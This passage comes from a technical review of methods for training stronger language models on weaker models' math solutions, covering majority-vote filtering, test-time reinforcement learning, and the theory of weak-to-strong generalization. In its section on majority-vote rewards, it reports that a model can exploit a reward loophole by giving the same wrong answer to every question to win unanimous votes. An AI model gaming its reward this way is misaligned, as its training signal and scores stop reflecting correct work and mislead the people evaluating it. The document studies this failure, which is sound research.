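If each copy is also right on half of them, the copies are both right as often as they are both wrong, however much their errors overlap. Precision is then $1/(1+c)$, which is 94% at $c = 0.06$, 77% at $c = 0.30$, and 63% at $c = 0.60$. Two copies of one model probably have a higher $c$ than Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b. Kim and colleagues' data offer some support for this. A Llama model that handles images and the related text-only model it probably builds on chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong.

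The precision of the second round is not reported, so neither $r$ nor $c$ is known. Yang and colleagues warn that repeating the selection can lower performance if the data are poor or the model overfits. A better test would be to train the copies on half of the selected questions and compare their answers only on the other half. Then neither copy would check an answer it had been trained on, although both would still have any misreadings they inherited from Llama2-70b.

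### When training rewards the majority answer

Training repeatedly on a model's own votes can make a common mistake nearly certain. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, the method whose pseudo-labels Wang and colleagues analyzed. Each update rewards solutions that end in the majority answer, which makes those solutions more likely in the next vote.

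Take the roommates example, where the model answers 15 half the time and 25 with probability 0.3. Suppose that each update doubles the odds of the majority answer and leaves the other answers in their old proportions:

| Updates | Probability of 15 | Probability of 25 | All other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% |
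| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

If 25 had started as the majority answer, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 97% instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, the probability of the most common answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

If the loop trained on only one question, it couldn't turn a wrong majority into a right one. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model can outperform the majority vote it started from. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy of 64-sample votes on 500 MATH problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes on different questions mostly cancel out in an update unless the errors have something in common.

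*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy under this kind of training can improve and then collapse. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such a collapse to a loophole in the reward, which the model exploits by repeatedly giving the same incorrect final answer. For example, a model that answers 1 to every question gets a unanimous vote and full reward each time. A vote-share filter would then have a yield of 100% and almost no precision. The written reasoning stays largely intact, and scores on coding and general-knowledge tests hardly change, so tests in other subjects might not reveal the problem.

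How soon this happens depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared several models under prolonged training with majority votes or the model's own confidence as the reward. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a math-specialized model, remained stable with majority votes on MATH. It still collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was confidence. Many later methods filter or reweight the votes, but according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most still depend on how often an answer occurs.

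#### Wrong majorities on harder problems

The loop does the most damage where the majority is most often wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities on math benchmarks rises sharply with difficulty. To counter this, their method has a language model translate each solution into a short program, runs the program, and gives the solution extra votes if the output matches the solution's answer.

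The program check also helped more on harder problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest level of MATH, from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest, and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. Running code counts as outside help, so this method doesn't solve the label-free problem. It can also miss a shared misreading, since running "10 + 5" confirms the wrong answer, 15.

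#### Fine-tuning on majority answers in chart reading

Supervised fine-tuning on majority answers can also go wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tests this on questions about charts. A program draws the same data in eight styles. The correct answer never changes, so a reliable model should give the same answer each time. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on its own majority answers to 250 chart questions, without discarding weak majorities. They then tested it on the chart types used in training and on two types left out.

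Khanbayov and Kurban ran the experiment five times. The accuracy of the majority answer fell every time, by 4 to 21 percentage points on the trained chart types and by 10 to 27 on the types left out of training. On the left-out types, the model's answers agreed with each other more after every run. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the drop largely to wrong majorities, which the training reinforced. Wrong majorities can't explain the whole drop, because the model got no labels for the chart types where accuracy fell most. Some of it may come from the fine-tuning settings, which they didn't vary.

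They also derive a condition under which agreement does guarantee a correct answer. Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer to a question and $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong one. Define

$$L = \frac{1-P}{\beta},$$

which is large when wrong answers are spread over many values. If a wrong answer is the model's favorite, its probability is $\beta = (1-P)/L$, which can't exceed $1/L$. Any answer with a higher probability must therefore be correct. In the roommates example, $L = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4$, so the guarantee starts at 71%. After the five updates in the table above, $L$ has fallen to 1.01, and the guarantee starts at 99%. Rewarding agreement thus removes the spread among wrong answers that made agreement informative.

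A user without gold answers can't compute $L$. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest estimating it on charts with known answers and applying the threshold elsewhere. On questions where the majority answer is wrong, they report a median $L$ between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, although they describe $L$ as not yet measured in their limitations section. Even a well-measured median wouldn't be enough to guarantee a result for the whole pool, because half of those questions have a lower $L$ and the guarantee has to use the lowest.

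### Looking for a more independent second opinion

If repeated samples share the same misreading, changing the question's form can help. In Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 64.4% of the questions correctly from a single image. A vote among eight samples from the same image also scored 64.4%, while a vote among eight drawings of the same data scored 70.1%. The other two models showed similar gains. The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching the plotting software altered the answers far more than changing colors or fonts did.

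The equivalent in math is to reword the problem. "Double Bob's number, then add five" is harder to misread than "five more than twice as many". One version of Zhang and colleagues' method uses reworded questions. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared this version with plain majority voting on eight benchmarks and reports gains of 2.8 points with Llama3.2-3B, 0.3 with Qwen3-4B and none with Qwen3-8B. The rewording came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which someone without outside help wouldn't have. A weak model could do the rewording, but if it overlooks "twice" when solving the problem, it may also leave the word out when rewording it.

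Du and colleagues leave the question alone and change the model. Their method, also called Dual Consensus, works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 16 solutions.
2. A temporary copy of the model takes one training step that makes the tokens in those solutions less likely. The loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, which is 0.7 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.99$, so the step mainly suppresses choices the model was sure of.
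3. The altered copy writes another 16 solutions.
4. A program scores each answer by its vote shares in the two sets and takes the answer with the highest score as the pseudo-label.

The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares,

$$S = \frac{2 p_0 p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

where $p_0$ is the answer's share among the original model's solutions and $p_1$ its share among the copy's. An answer needs support in both sets, because $S$ is zero whenever either share is zero.

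In the roommates example, the original shares are 0.5 for 15 and 0.3 for 25. Suppose the training step cuts the share of 15 to 0.2 and leaves 25 at 0.3. Then 15 scores $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ and 25 scores 0.30, so the correct answer ranks slightly higher. If the share of 15 falls only to 0.3, it scores 0.38 and the wrong answer still ranks first.

The method depends on wrong favorites losing more support than right ones. The training step suppresses answers the model gave with high confidence, whether or not they are correct. If the correct answer, 25, had been the favorite with a share of 0.5 and had lost as much support as 15 does in the first case, the method would have replaced it with a wrong answer.

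Du and colleagues prove that their method picks the correct answer where majority voting picks a wrong one, under three assumptions:

- One wrong answer is much more probable than the correct one.
- The training step sharply reduces the probability of that wrong answer, while the correct answer keeps a much larger fraction of its original probability.
- There are enough samples for the vote shares to match the underlying probabilities.

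The proof depends almost entirely on the middle assumption. That assumption comes close to assuming that the altered copy can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what the method needs to show. The proof also compares the correct answer only with the wrong majority answer, so another wrong answer could still score higher than both. It does not cover questions on which the majority was already right.

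The experiments give a better idea of how much the score helps. Du and colleagues use the pseudo-labels in reinforcement learning, with half the reward for solutions that match the original majority answer when it differs from the pseudo-label. The altered copy's solutions join the training only when the model's recent votes have been fairly united. They removed one part at a time, using Qwen3-8B-Base and averaging over five benchmarks:

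| Version | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 56.3% |
| Plain majority vote instead of the harmonic mean | 56.0% |
| No half reward | 55.4% |
| Altered copy's solutions always in training | 53.4% |

The harmonic mean, which is meant to catch wrong majorities, added only 0.3 points. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the five benchmarks, it added 0.4 points, or about two of the 480 answers graded. Du and colleagues' plots show that their pseudo-labels were more accurate during training than those from majority voting, but little of that improvement shows up in the final scores. Pooling all 32 solutions in one vote did much worse, averaging 51.5%, so the altered copy is a poor solver on its own.

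The method can't correct an error that survives the unlearning step. Du and colleagues acknowledge that when the model and its altered copy share a strong bias, their agreement can reinforce it. The method is also sensitive to the size of the training step, and they found that different models need different sizes. The average for Qwen3-8B-Base was 55.3% with a step one third as large and 54.5% with a step about two thirds larger. Both are below the 56.0% for the version with a plain majority vote, so the harmonic mean helps only at a well-chosen step size, which a user without gold answers has no reliable way to find.

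## How filtering removes hard questions

Even a filter that never accepted a wrong answer would pass on some of the weak model's limits, because it can keep only questions that the weak model solves. Take 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. On each attempt, the weak model solves an easy question with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.5, and no two of its wrong answers are the same. With ten samples per question, a vote-share filter gives these results:

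| Votes required | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Hard share of the selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 6 | 499 | 188 | 27% |
| 8 | 465 | 27 | 6% |
| 10 | 174 | fewer than 1 | 0.3% |

The filter's precision is 100% at all three thresholds, but almost no hard questions remain at the last one. An agreement filter also favors easy questions. If the strong model solves 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, both models are right on 86% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, and hard questions make up 29% of the selection.

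### Drift in difficulty and topic

Shi and colleagues measured this effect on MATH with their vote-share filter, which counts how many of the weak model's ten solutions end in the same answer. The whole pool had an average difficulty of 3.48 on the dataset's scale from 1 to 5. Requiring all ten solutions to agree lowered the average to 2.66.

Filtering also changed the mix of topics. Counting and probability made up 10.79% of the pool but only 4.31% of the strictest selection, so a question on this topic was about 40% as likely to be selected as the average question. Smaller topics generally lost the most. The strictest selection therefore provides few training examples on some topics that the test still covers.

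### Accuracy at each threshold

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two strong models on the filtered solutions. Llama 3 70B learned from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DeepSeek 67B learned from DeepSeek 7B Chat. The table shows the strong models' test accuracy in percent, with the weak model's own accuracy in the first row:

| Training set | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
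| (Weak model) | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 11.4 |
| Unfiltered | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| 30% threshold | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.5 | 29.8 | 71.0 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 31.4 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 33.2 | 69.1 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Gold solutions | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

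(The paper's text gives 18.2 for unfiltered Llama training on MATH, but its results table has 27.2, and only that number fits the PGR it reports.)

On MATH, Llama improves by about seven points as the threshold rises from 30% to 70%, then drops to 22.6% at 100%, below its weak teacher's score. DeepSeek does best at the loosest threshold and scores nine points lower at 90%. On GSM8K, filtering clearly helps both models, but the threshold matters much less.

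These differences have to be compared with the sampling error of the test. For a model that solves 30% of 500 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{500}} \approx 2 \text{ points},$$

so Llama's scores at 70%, 80% and 90% are too close to rank. The two large drops on MATH are well outside this error. On the larger GSM8K test, the standard error is about 1.1 points at Llama's accuracy, so Llama's scores between the 30% and 90% thresholds are indistinguishable.

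Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to the loss of hard and varied questions. That is plausible, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer questions, and they didn't hold the number fixed. They trained for two passes over the data in batches of 128, so with one solution per question, 6,000 questions would give about 94 updates to the model and 600 would give about nine. A model could do badly after nine updates however hard the questions were. Comparing the strictest selection with a random sample of the same size from a looser one would help separate the two explanations.

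#### Why the best threshold depends on the weak model

A more accurate weak model can use a stricter threshold because its correct answers get more votes. Suppose one weak model has a 0.5 chance of solving a question, another has a 0.3 chance, and their wrong answers are scattered. The correct answer gets at least seven votes out of ten 17% of the time with the better model but only 1% of the time with the other. With a threshold of three votes, the rates are 95% and 62%. A 70% threshold would therefore remove almost all of the less accurate model's questions except the easiest. If that model's wrong answers are scattered, three matching votes are already fairly good evidence that an answer is correct.

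This fits the MATH results, where Llama 3 8B solves 24% of test problems and DeepSeek 7B solves 11%. But two curves are too few to establish a rule, and on GSM8K both pairs score highest at 70% even though one weak model is far more accurate than the other.

Borrowing a threshold from another pair of models doesn't work either. Llama's best threshold on MATH, 70%, gives DeepSeek 16.4%, slightly less than it scores without filtering. DeepSeek's best threshold, 30%, gives Llama 27.2%, the same as its unfiltered score. Shi and colleagues found the best thresholds by comparing test scores, which requires gold answers, and they list selecting the threshold automatically as an open problem.

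### Putting the discarded questions back

To recover the hard questions, Shi and colleagues add a second stage:

1. Fine-tune the strong model on the solutions that passed the first filter.
2. Have this model write several solutions to each discarded question.
3. Keep the questions where its most common answer reaches a second vote-share threshold.
4. Add them to the first selection, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on everything.

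The idea is that the newly trained strong model can solve questions that its teacher couldn't. This brings some hard questions back, but in the plotted example the average difficulty stays below about 3.2, compared with 3.48 for the whole pool.

The paper reports that the second stage improves performance consistently across thresholds, but its detailed results are more mixed. The table below compares each second-stage model with the first-stage model it builds on. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

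| Model and dataset | Best first-stage score | Best second-stage score | Second-stage settings that improved | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, GSM8K | 80.3% | 81.5% | 16 of 16 | +0.8 points |
| Llama, MATH | 34.4% | 35.2% | 4 of 15 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 71.1% | 72.9% | 12 of 16 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 21.2% | 21.8% | 8 of 13 | +0.1 |

The gains in best score on MATH are four questions for Llama and three for DeepSeek. Reporting the best of many settings also exaggerates the result. If 15 equally good settings had independent errors of two points each, the highest score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. The actual bias is smaller because all the models answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. But it could easily exceed a gain of 0.8 points.

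There is no good evidence that the second stage helps Llama on MATH. The evidence is better on GSM8K, where the average setting improved for both models.

Shi and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems, where the standard error is only about 0.6 points. The first-stage models scored 20.0% at the 30% threshold, 17.6% at 40% and 16.8% at 50%, so the decline at stricter thresholds isn't just noise from the small test. Nine of the ten second-stage models they retested beat the model they were built on, and the average gain across all ten was 1.6 points. The gain was largest, at 2.6 points, where the first threshold had been 50%, and only 0.6 points where it had been 30%. The second stage seems mostly to undo the damage from an overly strict first filter.

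That check leaves out three second-stage settings, all of which had done worse than their first-stage models on the 500-question test. The larger set may also overlap with the training pool. An appendix calls it the original MATH test set, but the training pool of 6,000 problems and the other 6,000 that Yang and colleagues used for their weak models together make up all 12,000 problems outside the 500-question test. The main text describes the larger set as untrained, which suggests that Shi and colleagues avoided the overlap, but they don't explain how.

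The second filter appears to be necessary. When Shi and colleagues added all the new answers without it, Llama's GSM8K score fell below its first-stage score by 0.7 points at a first threshold of 50%, 1.2 at 60% and 0.5 at 80%, and didn't change at 70%. They compare these results with the best of several second thresholds, which favors the filter, but the average score over those thresholds is still 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than the unfiltered score.

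A third round with DeepSeek raised its best score by another 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. On each benchmark, only one of the three thresholds tested gave an improvement.

### When a student can go beyond its labels

Shi and colleagues explain their results with a theory from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). The theory describes how a student can correct its teacher's errors on questions that have pseudo-labels and generalize to questions that have none. Both effects depend on *neighbors*, which are questions that are close variations of each other, such as paraphrases.

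Suppose the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, and most wrongly labeled questions have correctly labeled neighbors. The student can't copy a wrong label without also getting some of those neighbors wrong. If it fits most of the labels, it will tend to give correct answers even where the label is wrong. The same applies to an unlabeled question with enough labeled neighbors, because a mistake on it would also mean mistakes on neighbors whose labels the student has learned to match.

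To state this exactly, let $S$ be the questions with pseudo-labels and $T$ the rest. After filtering, these are the kept and the discarded questions. A set $B$ *expands* into a set $A$ with factor $c$ if every relevant part $U$ of $B$ that makes up more than a fraction $q$ of it satisfies

$$P(\text{neighbors of } U \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B).$$

For example, if $c = 0.8$, the neighbors of any relevant tenth of $B$ make up more than 8% of $A$. The relevant sets are the sets of right or wrong answers that the student could produce while treating neighbors alike. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of the pseudo-labels, $d$ the fraction of pseudo-labels that the student doesn't match, and $r_S$ and $r_T$ the fractions of $S$ and $T$ where the student gives a different answer to at least one neighbor.

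#### Correcting the teacher's errors

For the kept questions, the correctly labeled ones must expand into the wrongly labeled ones. The theorem also requires $\alpha < 1/2$ and $q < \frac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha)$. The fraction of $S$ where the student either departs from the label or treats neighbors differently must be at most $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$. Then

$$\text{error on } S \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r_S + d + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

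If 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 15% of all labels, $r_S = 0.02$, and $c = 0.8$, then the bound on the student's error rate is about 12%, so the student makes fewer mistakes than its labels contain. With $c = 0$, the bound would be 36%, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

#### Extending to questions without labels

For the discarded questions, the ones the student gets wrong must expand into the correctly labeled part of $S$, and the ones it gets right must expand into the wrongly labeled part. If the student also satisfies $d + r_T < c(1-q-\alpha)$, then

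$$\text{error on } T \le \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)r_T + \max\left(q,\ \frac{d-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right).$$

The co-training result of Blum and Mitchell is the special case with $c = 1$, $q = 0$ and $r_T = 0$.

Heavy filtering makes the expansion condition in this theorem harder to satisfy. A stricter threshold lowers $\alpha$, which helps, but it also moves hard questions into $T$ and leaves mostly easy ones in $S$. The condition requires a discarded question about counting and probability to have close variations among the kept questions, and the strictest filter has removed many of those. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = 0.1$, $r_T = 0.02$ and $q = 0.05$, the bound on the student's error is about 7% if $c = 0.8$ and 52% if $c = 0.2$. At $c = 0.1$, the condition on the student fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

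Expansion compares fractions of $S$ and $T$, so a smaller $S$ doesn't lower $c$ by itself. The theorem therefore covers the change in the kind of questions, but not the harm from training on too few.

It is unclear how well the theory fits math. Lang and colleagues study classification with a fixed set of labels, and their bounds apply within each class. In math, an answer can be almost any number, and the student learns from whole reasoning chains. Shi and colleagues use the theory as an explanation but don't measure $c$ on their questions.

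Lang and colleagues did measure it in a small test on movie reviews. Their teacher was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative in the opposite case. It gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained text model, and the neighbors were paraphrases. For negative reviews, $c$ was 0.85, and the student's error was 4% compared with 11% for the rule. For positive reviews, $c$ was 0.50, and the student did no better than the rule, with 35% compared with 33%. On reviews without a label, the student had errors of 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. (All the student's errors are the worst of five training runs.)

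### Evidence that easy questions can help

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that their learned predictor, which scores a solution from the weak model's hidden state, selects easy questions. But they suggest this helps the student by acting like a curriculum that starts with easy material.

They tested the idea on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. The weak model was Qwen3-0.6B, and every training set had 50,000 puzzles. One of them had the same spread of difficulty as the predictor's selection but was otherwise random. The columns show the size of the student:

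| Training set | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Selected puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Selected puzzles, gold labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Unselected puzzles, gold labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

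Easier puzzles raised the scores of the two smaller students by 2.7 points each but lowered those of the two larger students by 1.0 and 2.2 points. The smaller students' gains may come partly from better labels in the easier set, since a weak model usually gets more of the easy puzzles right, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the label accuracy of the first two sets as comparable.

The last two rows don't have that problem because all their labels are gold. The predictor's choice of puzzles helped the 1.7B and 14B students and slightly hurt the other two. Selecting easy puzzles can therefore work well, but not consistently, and the selected puzzles may differ from the others in ways besides difficulty.

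The contrast with Shi and colleagues is sharper in math. With Qwen3-1.7B as the weak model, 83% of the questions the predictor selected came from the two easiest levels of the Omni-MATH pool, although those levels held only 25% of the pool's questions. The predictor selected 51 of the 1,847 questions in the two hardest levels, and only ten of those 51 had correct answers. A 4B student trained on this selection still did almost as well on AIME as one trained on gold answers.

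Shi and colleagues' own results resolve part of the disagreement. Llama's MATH score rose by seven points between the 30% and 70% thresholds, presumably because more of the labels were correct, even though the questions were getting easier. Losing hard questions did visible harm only at thresholds above 70%.

The training methods also differ. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compare selections of equal size, so stricter selection never means less data. In math, they make 20 passes over the selected questions rather than two, and the student learns by reinforcement from its own solutions instead of copying the weak model's. A few hundred easy questions may be enough for that kind of training but too few for Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning. Neither team varied difficulty in math while keeping label accuracy, the number of questions and the amount of training fixed, which would be necessary to find out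 whether difficulty itself matters.

Some easy questions may also teach the skills needed for hard ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on the theory of Lang and colleagues and divides examples by the patterns they contain. The weak model can use only easy patterns, while the strong model can also learn hard ones. Examples with only an easy pattern get good labels but teach the strong model little new. Those with only a hard pattern get unreliable labels. Examples with both are the most useful, because the weak model can label them correctly and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from them.

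For instance, a weak model can find the number of ways to arrange three books by listing all six. A strong model could learn from the same question to multiply 3 × 2 × 1, a method that also works for ten books, where listing is impractical. Two selections with the same average difficulty could contain very different numbers of such questions. If this explanation is right, a filter does the most harm when it removes easy questions that teach methods for harder ones.

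Shin and colleagues propose a way to find these examples without gold answers. They set aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence, then find the remaining examples whose internal representations most resemble those of the ones set aside. They developed this method for tasks with a fixed set of labels. In math, a user could try replacing the confidence score with the vote share and favoring the accepted questions that most resemble the rejected ones.

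## Fine-tuning on the selected subset

Yang and colleagues use Llama2-70b, a 2023 model, as the strong model in most of their experiments. Each question that passes their agreement filter has one reasoning chain from the weak model and one from Llama2-70b, so they train three copies of Llama2-70b: one on the weak model's chains, one on Llama2-70b's chains, and one on both. After training, the copies can solve problems without examples in the prompt.

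In the optional second round, the filter compares new answers from the two copies trained on a single kind of chain, and three fresh copies of the original Llama2-70b learn from the solutions it keeps. The table shows GSM8K test accuracy in percent after the first and second rounds, as Yang and colleagues report it:

| Weak model | Weak model's chains | Strong model's own chains | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
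| Llama2-7b | 53.7 → 57.5 | 61.7 → 63.8 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Gemma-2b | 42.9 → 45.0 | 59.2 → 60.1 | 53.2 → 56.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 65.2 → 66.7 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 68.1 → 68.4 |

(In the second round, the column headings only record where the chains originated, since copies of Llama2-70b wrote all of them.)

All nine scores rose, by 1.9 points on average, even though a match between two copies of one model is weaker evidence of a correct answer. The standard error of a score is about 1.3 points, and six of the gains are less than twice that. Chance is a less likely explanation for all nine gains together, although the models share a test set and much of their training data.

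### Who wrote the chains matters more than the filter

To find out where the gain comes from, Yang and colleagues also trained Llama2-70b on all the solutions without filtering, and on only those whose final answer matched the hidden gold answer. They did this separately for the weak model's chains and the strong model's own:

| Weak model | Author of the chains | All solutions | Selected by agreement | Truly correct |
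| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2b | Weak model | 29.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Gemma-2b | Strong model | 58.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama2-7b | Weak model | 42.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-7b | Strong model | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7b | Weak model | 61.3 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7b | Strong model | 62.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |

(The paper prints two slightly different first-round scores for each kind of Mistral-7b chain, so two entries here differ from the first table by less than a point.)

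With Gemma-2b's chains, the filter raises accuracy by 13.9 points, and a perfect filter would add only another 3.5. With the strong model's own chains, the filter adds 0.6 points, or eight test questions. Changing which model writes the chains makes the largest difference. The selected chains from the two models answer the same questions with the same final answers, but the strong model's own chains give a score 16.3 points higher.

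Fine-tuning the strong model on its own unfiltered chains gives higher accuracy (58.6%) than fine-tuning it on truly correct chains from Gemma-2b (46.4%), even though more than 40% of its own chains probably end in a wrong answer. The effect of which model wrote the chains shrinks as the weak model improves. It is 8.0 points for Llama2-7b and disappears for Mistral-7b, which solves almost as many problems as the strong model does with examples in its prompt.

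Because the selected final answers are identical, the difference must come from the reasoning in the solutions. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would have written itself. Imitating a weak model may also keep a student near the weak model's level. After training on all the weak solutions, Llama2-70b scores only 3.9 points above Gemma-2b, 8.6 above Llama2-7b and 1.8 above Mistral-7b.

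The controls don't fully isolate the effect of correct answers, because filtering also changes the amount of training. Yang and colleagues go through the GSM8K data twice in batches of eight, so 7,000 solutions give 1,750 updates. If the filter keeps about 1,100 questions with Gemma-2b, as the precision formula suggests, the selected solutions give only about 280 updates. Some of the 13.9-point gain could therefore come from training less on Gemma-2b's solutions. Training on a random sample of 1,100 weak solutions would test this, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

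Any of several differences could also account for the 4.7-point gap between the agreement filter and the gold filter. Llama2-70b probably solved about 4,000 of the 7,000 questions, and the gold filter keeps all of those solutions. The agreement filter can keep a correct solution only if Gemma-2b also solved the question, and it lets in some wrong solutions. The student trained on the agreement subset therefore sees fewer, easier and less accurate examples.

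### The headline gain and the in-context baseline

The best score with Gemma-2b as the weak model is 60.1%, which is 31 points higher than training on all of Gemma-2b's solutions. But Llama2-70b already scored 56.5% without any training when it had four of those solutions in its prompt. Compared with that, fine-tuning added 3.6 points. The same comparison for all three weak models looks like this:

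| Weak model | In-context learning | Best fine-tuned model | Gain over in-context learning | Gain over training on all weak solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2b | 56.5% | 60.1% | 3.6 | 31.1 |
| Llama2-7b | 59.1% | 63.8% | 4.7 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-7b | 61.6% | 68.4% | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The two measures of gain rank the weak models in opposite orders. Gemma-2b has the largest headline gain because Llama2-70b scores 27 points lower when fine-tuned on all of Gemma-2b's solutions than it does with in-context learning. Even a perfect filter wouldn't have made the solutions from Gemma-2b or Llama2-7b good training data, because Llama2-70b still scores below in-context learning when fine-tuned only on the correct ones.

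In terms of performance gap recovered, the best Gemma-2b student reaches about 75%. In-context learning alone gives

$$\frac{56.48 - 25.17}{71.95 - 25.17} \approx 67\%.$$

Fine-tuning is still useful because it stores in the parameters an ability that otherwise depends on examples in the prompt. Before training, Llama2-70b solved only 18.35% of the problems when the prompt contained no examples. After training on its own unfiltered solutions, it scored about as well as it had with examples, or slightly better.

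The choice of examples for the prompt can matter more than the fine-tuning. A different, carefully chosen set of four examples raised in-context learning accuracy by 7.6 points, from 56.5% to 64.1%. Yang and colleagues had the strong model solve the training questions again with these examples, filtered its solutions by agreement, and fine-tuned on the remaining solutions, which raised accuracy by another 0.7 points, to 64.8%. They say that finding good examples in this setting is difficult and leave the problem open, so a user without gold answers can't count on the 7.6-point gain.

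### Results on MATH

On MATH, a student trained on all 6,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions scored 10.0%, below Gemma-2b's own 11.6%. The difference is eight of 500 test questions, which is too small to show that the student is worse than Gemma-2b, but there is no sign of improvement either.

The filter kept only 448 questions for Gemma-2b and 584 for Mistral-7b. For their main results, Yang and colleagues topped these sets up with random mismatches to 1,000 and 2,000 questions, but they also report results without the additions:

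| Training chains | Gemma-2b, 448 questions | Gemma-2b, 1,000 questions | Mistral-7b, 584 questions | Mistral-7b, 2,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model's | 11.0% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 14.8% |
| Strong model's own | 11.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Both | 13.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.8% |

(One appendix table appears to have swapped the larger sets' results for the two weak models. The numbers here follow the main chart, which agrees with two other tables.)

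The additions changed accuracy by −2.0 to +4.2 points, with an average of +1.0. The standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so only the increase from 11.4% to 15.6% stands out. One large change among six comparisons is weak evidence. If the increase is real, it probably comes from extra practice at writing solutions, because about nine in ten of the added solutions were wrong, judging by the accuracy of the combined sets.

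Without the additions, filtering the weak model's chains helped little. Compared with training on all of them, it raised accuracy by one point for Gemma-2b and lowered it by two for Mistral-7b. Better selection could have helped. Training on only the correct solutions gave 15.6% accuracy with Gemma-2b's 644 and 16.6% with Mistral-7b's 861, not far below the 17.8% from gold solutions. The agreement filter misses much of this gain because many of the matching answers it selects on MATH are wrong.

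For Llama2-7b, Yang and colleagues added nothing to the selected subset. They don't report how many questions they kept, but their accuracy percentages are consistent with 334. Students scored 10.8% when trained on the weak model's chains, 11.8% on their own chains and 14.0% on both, compared with 5.8% after training on everything.

In-context learning again explains part of the improvement. It scores 11.4% to 12.6% on MATH, depending on the weak model, and the best of the three students scores 2.6 to 3.0 points higher, a difference of at most 15 questions. Picking the best student by test score also exaggerates the gain.

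### Training on both kinds of chain

Training on both chains doesn't always give the best accuracy on a single attempt. With Gemma-2b on GSM8K, it scores 56.0% after the second round, while the strong model's own chains alone give 60.1%. But when the models make ten attempts at each question, the one trained on both chains is usually the most likely to be right at least once. The table shows how often this happened, using the second-round models for GSM8K and the first-round models for MATH:

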